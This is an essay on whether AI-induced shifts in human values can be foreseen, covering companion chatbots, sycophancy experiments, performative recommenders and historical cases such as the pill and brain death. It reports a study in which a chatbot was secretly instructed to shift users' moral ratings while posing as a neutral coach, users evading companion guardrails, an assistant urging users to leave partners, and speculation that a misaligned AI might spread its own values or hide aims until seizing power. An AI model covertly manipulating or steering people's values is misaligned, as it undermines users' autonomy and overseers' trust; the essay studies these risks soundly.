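# Can AI-Induced Shifts in Human Values Be Anticipated Before Deployment?

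## What would it mean for AI to shift human values, and to see the shift coming?

Technologies sometimes change what people consider right, normal or important. Philosophers call it techno-moral change when a technology helps alter moral beliefs and practices. A common example is the contraceptive pill, which contributed to the change in sexual morality in the 1960s and 1970s. Artificial intelligence may affect a very large number of people in this way at once. It also raises a difficulty that the pill did not. Developers try to build AI systems that follow human values, so if the systems change those values, the standard for judging the systems changes too. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, forecasting and computer science have tried several ways to foresee such changes before a system is widely used.

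AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, may change what people expect of their friends. Companions answer within seconds at any hour, so someone who uses one may come to feel that a friend who takes a day to reply is falling short. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, suggested that companions could shift expectations about availability much as email changed how fast coworkers expect an answer. Their 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments make the idea worth taking seriously but don't show that the shift has happened. Other interviews offer similar evidence. Several users in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) contrasted the chatbot's instant replies with friends who might not respond promptly, and a man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described the chatbot Grok as "the perfect model" against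 which he compared human beings.

Many people now use AI for companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of a representative sample of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Gallup found the same figure for companionship among more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

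Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to measuring this. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot, designed to agree with the user, or a neutral one. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The effect was small (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, was 0.18). In a three-week study with 1,364 people, satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), while the time people spent with others did not differ. Because both chatbots were equally available, the experiments provide evidence about expectations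 of being understood but leave open the question about availability.

### Values, norms, preferences and opinions

To tell whether those experiments changed anyone's values, we need to distinguish values from moral norms. A value is something a person or community holds to be important and uses to judge actions and outcomes, such as privacy or fairness. A moral norm is a shared rule about what people ought or ought not to do. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, the philosopher Swierstra (2013) describes a value as the "why" of a norm and a norm as the "how" of a value. For example, trust is a value, and the rule that people should keep their promises is a norm that goes with it. In friendship, the value would be being there for one another, and a norm might be answering a distressed message the same evening.

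Preferences are rankings of options, and they can change a good deal while values stay the same. Someone who cares about closeness as much as ever may prefer talking to a chatbot at three in the morning because everyone else is asleep. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of values but not the same thing. van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, similarly distinguish values from likings. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they treat a liking as a first reaction, which leaves open whether the thing is worth wanting. On their account, values are tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. A passing opinion is weaker still, since someone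 who gives it today might not give it next month.

A value shift is any lasting change in the values people hold, how they rank them or how they understand them. Value drift is a gradual value shift that nobody chose or reviewed. Neither term implies that the change is good or bad.

By these definitions, the chatbot experiments measured things related to values, but not values themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues recorded expectations and satisfaction. In a further study, they recorded a preference: of 500 people who tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. None of these results shows whether anyone now believes that friends *owe* each other quick or effortless understanding. To measure that norm, a researcher would have to ask people to judge a case, such as whether a friend who takes a day to answer is at fault. To measure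 the value, they would have to ask people to rank what matters to them, then ask again much later, because a shift has to last to count as one. Large repeated surveys such as the World Values Survey do something like this for whole societies, but their questions are very general.

### The kinds of value change

Values can change in several ways, and a method that detects one kind of change may miss another. The philosopher van de Poel (2018) proposed a taxonomy of these changes in *Design for value change*. He intended it for engineers, whose products stay in use while people's values change. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2023) illustrates the taxonomy with examples.

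Sometimes a new value appears, as when sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technology with the energy transition. An old value can also become relevant to a technology for the first time. Engineers designed wind turbines with sustainability in mind, and health became a consideration only when studies linked turbine noise to nuisance and mental health problems among people living nearby. Priorities can change as well. Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers and only gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. People can also reinterpret a value while keeping its name. Privacy once meant something more like a room of one's own and now usually means control over data. Finally, the practical requirements of a value can change. When the European Union outlawed battery cages for hens, animal welfare came to require a different kind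 of henhouse, though it had not necessarily become more important or acquired a new meaning.

Values can also fade. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives the example of chastity, which matters far less as a moral question in Western countries than it did before the sexual revolution of the 1960s.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose. Van Der Weij and colleagues concede that the car example could equally count as a new specification of "safety" if the value is described more abstractly. This makes forecasts harder to check, because two people who predicted different kinds of change could both cite the same event as confirmation. Reinterpretation is the hardest kind to catch. People surveyed in 1960 and people surveyed today could give identical answers to "how important is privacy to you?" and mean different things by "privacy". If AI companions alter friendship, they may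 well do it this way. People would go on rating friendship as highly as before, but "being there" would slowly come to mean answering at once.

### Why a moving target matters for alignment

AI alignment is the technical work of making sure that people can rely on an AI system to follow the values of some person or group. The particular preferences, values or principles that developers build the system to follow are its alignment target. In practice, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, developers mostly work with preferences, which they infer from what people choose. A common model holds that the probability of someone choosing option *c* is

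P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is how much the option is worth to the person, E averages over possible outcomes, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always pick the best option. Developers observe many choices, infer U from them, and then train the system to score well on U.

The utility function U does not change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual approach assumes a person's preferences are static, and that it is unclear what alignment means once they change.

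The first is that a system keeps following values people no longer hold. Many people once thought that social media platforms should remain largely unregulated for the sake of free speech. Van Der Weij and colleagues recount how fake news and polarisation then led people to consider truth and the prevention of harm as well when deciding which messages to allow. A moderation system that had perfectly learned the earlier priorities would have been well aligned with its users' former view, but not their current one.

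Second, a system can be aligned with values that it helped to produce. Suppose that a chatbot makes people a little less patient with their friends and a little fonder of instant agreement, and that its developer then trains the next version on those people's ratings. The new version will score better, partly because the old one changed what the raters prefer. This can happen without anyone lying or making a technical mistake, and the new version would pass an alignment test that compares it with its users' current preferences.

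The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to worry about the first half of that loop. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with versions of a language model that were either more or less relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, yet people's sadness at the end of conversations had grown over the month, and it had grown faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers concluded that short-term preferences, which developers typically use in training, overestimate long-term approval. Each participant's version stayed fixed, so the trial could not show what happens when a developer retrains on the altered ratings.

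### Early ignorance, late entrenchment

A developer who wants to know about such effects in advance faces a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but its effects are hard to know. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of how people live and is hard to change.

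Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend trying the technology on a small scale first. This can work. When a few people wore Google Glass, a pair of camera glasses, others felt watched even when the device wasn't recording. Their reaction revealed a spatial side of privacy that thinking about data alone would have missed. But that reaction was immediate, whereas a norm about reply times would take longer to form, and might do so only once most of one's friends had companions too.

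The second half of the dilemma still seems to apply to AI, even though a company can replace a model overnight. When updates and new guardrails (restrictions on what a chatbot will do) changed their companions' behaviour, the people Lee and colleagues studied wrote instructions to get around the guardrails, or copied their companions' saved memories to a rival company's service. OpenAI had much less power over what these users had come to want than over the model itself.

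The dilemma has a further complication when it concerns values. Swierstra points out that people need norms and values to judge whether a technological development is desirable. If the technology has changed those norms and values by the time its effects are clear, it has already influenced the people who judge it.

Institutions also find this sort of effect easy to ignore. *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (Swierstra, 2015) describes how technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, came to concentrate on "hard" impacts. These meet three criteria: they can be quantified, almost everyone agrees that they are harmful, and the technology directly causes them. A reactor explosion is one example. Soft impacts, which are effects on roles, norms, identities or values, tend not to meet at least one of the criteria. Plato described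 an early example, which meets none of them, when he complained that the alphabet would ruin people's memories.

The friendship case is easier to quantify than Plato's, and Ibrahim and colleagues have measured something close to it. But whether higher expectations of one's friends are a harm remains open to dispute, and users help to cause the effect by how they use the chatbot. Swierstra worries that soft impacts become "orphan impacts" for which nobody is accountable. He adds that the line between hard and soft impacts is gradual and changes over time. It is also partly rhetorical, since policymakers and companies draw it to mark what they are willing to answer for. Engineers and officials once treated "unnatural" as a clear objection to a product and paid little attention to whether it was sustainable, but now they do the reverse. So an effect that looks too soft to regulate today may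 look hard in twenty years, and anticipating that change would itself require foreseeing a shift in values.

### Four levels of foresight

"Anticipating" a value shift can mean quite different achievements. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What a method has to deliver | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A specific shift that could realistically happen | Norms about how fast friends should reply may change |
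| Direction | Which way the shift will go | People will expect faster replies |
| Size and date | How large the shift will be, and by when | The share of adults who call a day's silence rude will rise by ten points by 2032 |
| Attribution | How much of the shift is due to AI | Six of the ten points would not have occurred without AI companions |

Almost any shift in values is possible in some weak sense, so naming a possible shift is harder than it looks. Hopster distinguishes anticipating what might occur from predicting what will, and asks that anticipation keep to "realistic possibilities". To count as realistic, a possibility must be consistent with existing knowledge and have some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The friendship case qualifies, with email as its precedent.

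The direction of this shift is already uncertain. People may demand more of their friends because the chatbot has raised their standards, or less because it has met the need. Consistent with the second possibility, in the experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked their situation through enough (d = 0.26). One interviewee in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought that keeping up relationships with both people and chatbots gave a clearer sense of what people can realistically do, which would leave the norm roughly unchanged.

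A method for predicting the size and date of a shift has to beat a simple baseline forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Short experiments are an unsafe basis for long-term forecasts of such shifts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, extrapolating from the first session would have overstated the later appeal of relationship-seeking AI almost threefold.

To attribute a shift in values to AI, researchers need a comparison with a world that has less AI or none. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led to the AI use, the AI use had affected social life, or something else explained both. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for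 either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI. This is good evidence that AI use can increase loneliness. Effects on norms are harder to establish because people share norms. The participants' friends and colleagues presumably kept using AI, so any effect it had on the expectations of their whole circle would have reached both groups alike. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to compare communities rather than individuals.

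A method doesn't have to reach the levels in order. A trend line can give the size and date of a shift without identifying its cause, while a randomised trial can establish a cause but leave open what will happen in 2032. The same four levels apply to every method, whether it relies on historical cases, written scenarios, formal models, attitude forecasts, experiments or pre-release tests. Because of the Collingridge dilemma, it also matters for every method whether the answer arrives while the developer can still act on it.

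## By what routes can a technology, and AI in particular, change moral norms?

The idea that AI companions might change friendship was a realistic possibility partly because email offered a precedent. Many AI systems have no close precedent, so predictions about them have to be supported by a mechanism, an account of how the technology would cause the change. In 2023 the technology ethicists John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra listed six mechanisms: technology can add options, change what decisions cost, enable new relationships, change what people expect within relationships, shift the balance of power, and alter how people perceive a situation. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, call this the most comprehensive overview to date, but amend it. The list describes changes in what people believe and do, not whether their morals get better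 or worse.

### Options and costs

A new option can create a duty. Someone with two friends celebrating on the same evening once had to choose, and could do so with a clear conscience. With a car they can look in on both parties, and a friend they skip has grounds for complaint. (Philosophers more often cite the ventilator, which forced doctors to decide whether a patient whose brain had stopped working was dead.)

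Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, expect a similar change from agentic AI, meaning networks of AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some authors have begun to argue that doctors may acquire a professional obligation to use AI as it becomes more capable. If the systems outperform doctors at diagnosis, not using them may come to look like negligence. The first sign would be people having to explain why they did not use AI. Years before any guideline requires the software, a patient's lawyer might ask why nobody ran a scan through it.

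Technology also changes the effort, money or risk that an action involves. The contraceptive pill made sex outside marriage less risky, and anonymous commenting made it safer to insult strangers. Fake video made with AI, by contrast, makes the truth harder to establish. Danaher and Sætra see two possible responses. People may settle for something easier to get, such as reassurance or loyalty to their own side, or they may value truth more because it has become scarce. Either way, I expect people's behavior to change before their stated beliefs do.

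People still say that accuracy matters while they share videos without checking them, and this is the early sign that the norm is changing.

### Relationships

Trains and telephones let people form relationships with others far away. AI adds partners that are not human. Danaher has argued that a relationship with a machine can have the same kind of value as one with a person, while Sætra thinks that love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control. While such questions are open, people borrow etiquette from older kinds of relationships and argue about whether it fits. Online messaging led people to ask whether it is acceptable to "ghost" someone, and AI companions might lead them to ask whether a husband's nightly chats with one are cheating. Arguments of this kind would be the first thing to look for.

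Expectations can also change within existing relationships, as in the friendship case. The washing machine is an older, disputed example. On one account, it freed women to take paid work, which people then came to expect of them. On another, people began to expect cleaner clothes, and women did more washing. In medicine, Ranisch and Salloch suggest that patients used to polished answers at any hour may want the same from their doctors. Chatbots also tend to sound surer than they should, so a doctor who admits to being unsure may start to look less competent. Institutions could raise their expectations too. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, points out that tireless drone swarms for disaster response may lead emergency services to expect continuous preparedness.

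Apologies are a good early sign that a norm is changing. When people begin to apologize for taking three hours to answer a message, they have accepted that someone could blame them for the delay.

A technology can also change norms by shifting power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealerships before and after buyers could compare prices online. Salespeople had often lied and invented reasons to buy that day, but they bargained more honestly once customers could check the price and hang up the phone. A personal health assistant could do the same for patients by narrowing the knowledge gap between them and their doctors. It could also move authority from the doctor to the software, and to the clinic or insurer that runs it. In either case, the early sign is a change in who has to give reasons to whom, such as doctors starting to justify every departure from the software's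 advice.

### Perception, and the words people use for it

By showing parents a picture of the foetus, obstetric ultrasound let them see it as a patient whom doctors might treat. Sætra has suggested that AI could change how people see one another through "robotomorphy", in which people who spend a lot of time with robots, or use them to study humans, start to think of humans as robot-like. They then see human inconsistency as a fault to correct. Ranisch and Salloch raise the related possibility that patients who find a chatbot's simulated empathy as satisfying as a nurse's may come to regard empathy as a technique that anyone or anything can perform. An observer would probably notice this change in how people talk before noticing it in how they act, as they began to describe people with words for machines.

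Hopster and colleagues propose the amendment that words matter to the other five mechanisms as well. In their view, a technology changes what people can do, and the concepts people apply to the new situation then largely determine its moral effect. Smartphones made people expect quick replies online, which could be just a change of habit but becomes a change in morals once someone speaks of a "duty to respond". Concepts can also slow change. If people continue to reserve "moral agent" for human beings, they may absorb very capable AI systems without revising their moral norms much. The same chatbot could have different effects on friendship depending on whether people attribute a late reply to being "busy" or to "neglect".

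### How the mechanisms combine

One product usually changes norms through several mechanisms. An AI companion adds an option (company at three in the morning), makes it easier to confide a secret, offers a new kind of partner and may raise expectations of human partners. Technologies also interact. The car made drunk driving possible, and the alcohol interlock removes that option by stopping a car from starting if the driver has been drinking.

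Effects can also spread from individuals to organisations. Longo describes how habits at a control screen become rules. An interface puts certain alerts first, operators work in that order, and the order ends up in the training manual as the way the work ought to be done, even if nobody has debated it.

Technology can also have second-order effects, where a change in one norm leads to a change in another. The economist Marina Adshade argues that after contraception made sex outside marriage acceptable, some unmarried couples had children anyway, and the stigma on unmarried parents also weakened. AI could have a similar effect on friendship. If slow replies come to seem rude, people may let an AI assistant answer for them. A quick reply would then no longer show that a friend was paying attention, and a slow, clumsy message might come to seem more considerate. A forecaster who had correctly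 predicted that slow replies would seem rude would then be wrong about how people eventually saw them.

### Persuasion and delegation

The six mechanisms mostly change people's circumstances, and people then draw their own moral conclusions. A chatbot can argue for a moral conclusion directly. Newspapers and preachers do this too, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections and can do so with millions of people at once.

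Setting up a chatbot to try to covertly influence users' moral views takes very little work. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a prompt that told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while trying to move the user's rating of an immoral event on a nine-point scale. The chatbot was to push ratings that began below five up and those that began above five down, without telling the user. Reversing the direction would have meant editing two lines. This kind of influence is hard for outsiders to see because the conversations are private and users may feel they changed their own minds. The first visible sign might be people who have never met making the same argument in much the same words.

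Users often ask AI for moral judgements, so it can influence them without setting out to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Another AI model rated, among other things, how far users handed over their moral judgements. In the severe cases, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the answer with little reasoning of their own. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Other users asked for complete messages to send to partners and relatives, and some who sent them regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

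Severe delegation of moral judgement occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers found no user whose value judgements had demonstrably become untrue to their own values, but they could have detected this only if the user had expressed regret in the same conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that people delegate moral judgements, but it provides almost no evidence about how doing so affects their morals.

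A norm could shift without severe cases, though. If a great many people ask a few similar systems whether a friend has treated them badly, the systems' standard for bad treatment could spread because people keep applying it to one another. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received more approval than average, which gives a commercial reason to expect more of them.

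### Performative predictors

AI can also change norms through its predictions, without making arguments or giving verdicts. Nora Ammann describes this route in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. A performative predictor is a system whose predictions affect what it predicts. If the system scores better when its predictions come true, it can improve either by understanding people better or by making them easier to predict.

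Suppose a video platform tries to predict whether Ana will choose a cooking video on a given evening. She does so on 60% of evenings, with no pattern that anyone can find. The platform's best prediction is 0.6, which gives an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It then starts to put cooking videos at the top of her screen. She follows the suggestions, her other interests fade, and after some months she picks cooking on 90% of evenings. The best prediction is now 0.9, and the error has dropped to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 because Ana has changed, even though the platform's model of her is no better than before.

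Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call the two ways of improving learning and steering. Write R(φ, θ) for the error that a model θ makes on the behaviour people show while an earlier model φ is running. Once the platform deploys θ, its error is R(θ, θ), which splits into two parts:

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Ordinary training on past data reduces the first part of the sum. The bracketed part is the difference the new model makes by changing people's behaviour. A platform can reduce the whole sum by testing several versions on its users and keeping the one that does best. How much it can gain this way depends on its "performative power", roughly the largest average change in behaviour it could cause with any model available to it. In a theoretical market, personalisation increases this power and competition reduces it, even to zero if two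 firms offer perfect substitutes.

Ammann extends the argument from behaviour to values. An AI assistant has to predict what its user wants, and simple wants are easier to predict. In Ammann's example, the assistant does better because its user has stopped trying new dishes and always asks for a burger and fries. The same process in friendship or politics would leave people with cruder values, without anyone intending it.

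Parts of this loop occur in deployed systems. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a live platform, which ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a recommender can turn a temporary influence on people into a lasting one.

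Whether people become more predictable is less clear, and much of the evidence comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users consumed a narrower range of items over time under every recommender tested. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that some recommenders made shoppers more alike while others made them slightly more varied. A recommender's accuracy can also improve because some users leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of an outlet whose inflammatory content drives moderate readers away. The recommender then seems to perform better, even if the remaining readers have not changed.

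The weakest part of the argument is the claim that recommenders have an incentive to make users more predictable. A researcher who commented on Ammann's post objected that most recommenders just pick whatever the user is most likely to click now, and that clickbait may well make that user *less* predictable later. Platforms also don't aim for predictability itself. YouTube, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), moved from clicks to watch time as its main target around 2011–2012. The commenter added that systems trained to maximise engagement over long periods do have an incentive to change their users, but in whichever direction increases engagement, which might be towards erratic tastes. Ammann largely agreed about present systems and replied that some of the pressure comes from the economy around them. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since a company that keeps the most profitable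 version of its recommender can steer people even if none of its models plans ahead.

 

Recommenders demonstrably shape the behaviour they learn from, but nobody has yet shown that they simplify people's values because simple values are profitable. A direct test would give some users personalised recommendations and others a chronological feed for a year or more, then measure how well one fixed model predicts each group's behaviour. Because the model would stay the same, any difference would come from the people. The researchers would also have to track users who left, and ask everyone what mattered to them as well as recording what they watched.

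### Spreading values on purpose

A developer, or a government that pressures one, could also deliberately try to change people's values. The hidden instructions in the ethics-coach experiment are a small-scale example of how this could be done. A subtler method would be to have the assistant take a contested value for granted in millions of ordinary conversations without ever arguing for it.

An AI system might do the same on its own account, if training had left it with unusual values. People's values have always been open to influence, and a fluent system that talks to a large share of humanity could promote its own through essays, videos and casual remarks. Discussions of AI risk often imagine such a system hiding its aims until it can seize power, but a modest, likely influence on the future may be worth more to it than a slim chance of controlling everything. Open advocacy would at least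 be visible, and people could argue back. It is also unclear whether the result would be bad if the change were gradual and people were content with it.

Deliberate influence is easier to anticipate than the other routes in one respect, because somebody has chosen its direction. Anyone who can read the system's instructions knows before release which way it will push, though not how far people will move. Outsiders who cannot read them have to infer the direction from the system's behavior.

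### From mechanisms to forecasts

Ranisch and Salloch applied the six mechanisms to agentic AI in medicine before such systems were in wide use, so their results are a fair indication of what the list can achieve. They used it to identify specific areas to examine, including a possible duty for doctors to use AI, the standing of empathy, and the limits of what counts as medical data. This work is at the naming level of the four, and they aim only to identify realistic possibilities.

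Their results also show why the direction of change is harder to predict. AI may save doctors time that they can spend with patients, but supervising a team of AI agents may use up that time. Health assistants may put patients on a more equal footing with doctors, but may also make both defer to the software. The list does not include the strength of each mechanism, so we cannot use it to predict which effect will be larger. Counting the mechanisms on each side does not help, because one may outweigh the rest. Hopster and colleagues add that different mechanisms can produce the same moral effect, which makes it difficult to identify what caused a shift even after it has occurred.

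The list includes mechanisms that push in opposite directions, so no outcome could disprove it. To make a testable prediction, a forecaster has to say which mechanism will dominate, which early sign should appear, and by when. For example, a forecaster might predict that by 2028 people who use AI companions will apologise for late replies more often than people who don't.

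## What do past cases of technology changing morals allow us to infer?

Past cases might show how strong the six mechanisms are and how long they take to work, because the outcomes are known. Philosophers of technology often discuss three medical cases. Moral ideas changed a good deal after the contraceptive pill and the mechanical ventilator were introduced, but the principles that organ transplantation challenged hardly changed, at least in the Netherlands.

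### The pill

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first birth control pill in 1960. People later called its effects a revolution, but *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) points out that the pill got little public attention at first. Even firm expectations held by people closest to the pill could be wrong. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who helped develop it, thought the Church would come to accept it, but the Pope rejected it in 1968.

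Much of the early argument about the contraceptive pill was over who should provide it. Some doctors prescribed it immediately, while others objected that it wasn't a medical treatment, since women took it for social reasons. In the late 1960s, students and staff at a Californian university were still debating whether the campus health service should give it to students. Many Black American women distrusted birth control programmes because of a long history of white control over Black sexuality, yet they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted higher birth rates. In 1975, many country music stations still refused to play Loretta Lynn's song "The Pill", which became a top-five hit anyway.

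Sex outside marriage became far more acceptable over roughly ten to fifteen years. It is much harder to say how much of this change the pill caused. The birth rate had already been falling for decades, though it fell faster after 1960, and the phrase "sexual revolution" goes back to the 1920s. Women were also campaigning for reproductive rights in the same years, and the pill and that movement may have helped each other.

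### The ventilator and the definition of death

Doctors began using mechanical ventilators in the early 1950s to keep patients breathing, without intending to change what death meant. But some patients' hearts kept beating while electroencephalography (EEG), a way of recording the brain's electrical signals that dated from the 1930s, showed no brain activity. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that doctors "had no language to describe them".

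In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII what to do. He replied that defining death was a job for doctors. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another took it to mean that they could withdraw the machines. A symposium of specialists in 1966 ended without agreement. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death, which soon became authoritative. The whole process had taken about fifteen years.

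Transplant surgery was developing at the same time. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967, and they needed organs from people who were indisputably dead. The committee avoided suggesting that this need had influenced its criteria, but some members did not want them to hold back transplantation, and critics have attacked the criteria for that reason ever since.

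The rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead survived all of this, but who counted as dead changed. A forecaster in 1950 could have correctly predicted that people would never accept taking hearts from the living and still have missed this change.

### The Dutch organ debate

Some moral principles can hold firm even when a technology puts pressure on them. *Forging a fit between technology and morality* (2010) traces the history of the debate over organ transplantation in the Netherlands and finds little sign that growing demand for transplants weakened people's objections to giving up their organs. Moral considerations had helped surgeons to develop and apply transplantation, but two principles, bodily integrity and self-determination, proved so robust that they contributed to a shortage of donor organs. The paper calls this a "moral stand-still". People responded to the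 shortage with technological experiments meant to relieve it and by reinterpreting more flexible parts of morality.

The standstill was only partial. In 2018 the Dutch parliament narrowly passed a law, in force since 2020, under which adults who never register a choice count as having no objection to donation. Anyone can still refuse, so self-determination has survived, but what it requires in practice has changed. The law passed more than sixty years after the first successful kidney transplant, and the definition of death had changed in between. It would have been correct to predict both that the Dutch would keep their principles and that the state would one day treat silence as permission.

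### Moral uncertainty as an explanation

People can sometimes replace one moral habit with another easily, much as they adjust after moving from the country to the city. Nickel and colleagues attribute the more painful changes to moral uncertainty, in which people don't know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them. Philosophers often use the term more narrowly, to mean not knowing which moral theory is correct, but nobody in the brain-death debate appealed to moral theories. Doctors were unsure whether a patient was dead, and therefore what they owed the patient.

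Such uncertainty is distressing, so people look for a concept or rule that others will accept too. Nickel and colleagues call this search moral inquiry. It can succeed, as it largely did with "brain death", or give way to a public controversy in which both sides have stopped looking for an answer.

Their account also helps explain why experts can worry about the wrong thing. Before home pregnancy tests reached the market in the late 1970s, doctors feared that women would misuse or misread them, and in 1976 one practitioner called for legislation against "such potentially dangerous kits". The first tests were complicated, so this fear of a hard impact had some basis. But the doctors mostly missed a larger soft impact, which was a change in who had authority over the news. Women could now find out before their doctors did, and many took the test alone and decided what to do before telling anyone.

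Uncertainty appears first among people who have to decide whether to use the technology, and it differs between them. Nickel and colleagues call this variation "differential disruption". For example, an unmarried student, a Catholic wife and a family doctor were each unsure about different aspects of the pill. Forecasters who interview early users should therefore ask them what they find hard to judge, as well as whether they approve.

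The warning may come late. In these cases, the record of moral uncertainty begins well after the technology was introduced, sometimes several years after. Some moral conflicts over technology also involve no uncertainty. When carmakers used software to cheat on emissions tests, people were indignant but had no doubt that it was wrong.

### Studies that isolate a technology's effect

Narratives like these cannot separate the effects of a technology from the effects of everything else that was happening at the time. Economists have tried to separate them by comparing places that got a technology at different times, or for reasons unrelated to their values.

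Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, studied the arrival of cable television in India, where popular soap operas showed city women who worked, ran businesses and controlled money. They used a survey that interviewed women in 2,700 households every year from 2001 to 2003. Of its 180 sampled communities, which they call villages although some were in Delhi, 65 already had cable at the start, 94 never got it, and 21 gained it during the survey. Those 21 provide the test. The analysis fits the equation

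attitude = β · cable + (a constant for each woman) + (a constant for each year) + error

where "cable" is 1 if the village has it that year and 0 if not. The constant for each woman removes every difference between women that stays the same over time, and the constant for each year removes trends that all villages share. What remains, β, is how much more attitudes changed where cable arrived.

On average, women said a husband could justifiably beat his wife in 1.6 of six situations, and cable reduced this number by 0.19. Among women who wanted more children, the share who wanted the next to be a boy fell by 12 percentage points from an average of 55%. Women also reported more say in household decisions. These changes appeared after an average of only six or seven months of cable. Before cable arrived, the villages that received it showed no sign of changing faster than others, which makes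 an earlier trend a less likely explanation.

The finding looks weaker after Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the published version in *All You Need is Cable TV?*. They could mostly reproduce the results with the original data and code. But cable had almost no effect on women without education, who made up 53.8% of the women in the survey. The published version also misdescribed one of the six questions about beating, which asked about a wife who misused household money, not a family that failed to hand over expected money or jewellery. Without that question, the estimated effect on tolerance of beating fell from 0.16 to 0.11 and was only marginally significant. The share of women who said that beating was *never* justified did not change. With only 21 villages changing, the study also had little statistical power, so even its significant results could be due to chance.

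Cable may therefore have reduced the number of accepted reasons for beating a wife without changing the norm that permitted it. Jensen and Oster acknowledge that some women may also have learned from television what an interviewer would like to hear. Three years of data also cannot establish that a change lasted. Still, of the cases considered here, the study comes closest to testing how quickly a medium can change what people say about right and wrong, and it suggests that some of these stated views can change within months.

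In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that men came to do the fieldwork in societies that used ploughs because ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and that people then came to think women belonged at home. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, found that descendants of plough-using societies do hold less egalitarian views about women and work today.

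Societies that already favoured men may have been more likely to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used crop suitability to test whether the plough itself changed views of women. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, so how well the land suits each group of crops predicts whether a society adopted the plough. If crop suitability affects views of women only through the plough, any differences in those views that it predicts must come from the plough. This method supported their original result. They also compared immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country, with the same laws and labour market. Those whose ancestors had used ploughs still held less equal views of women and men.

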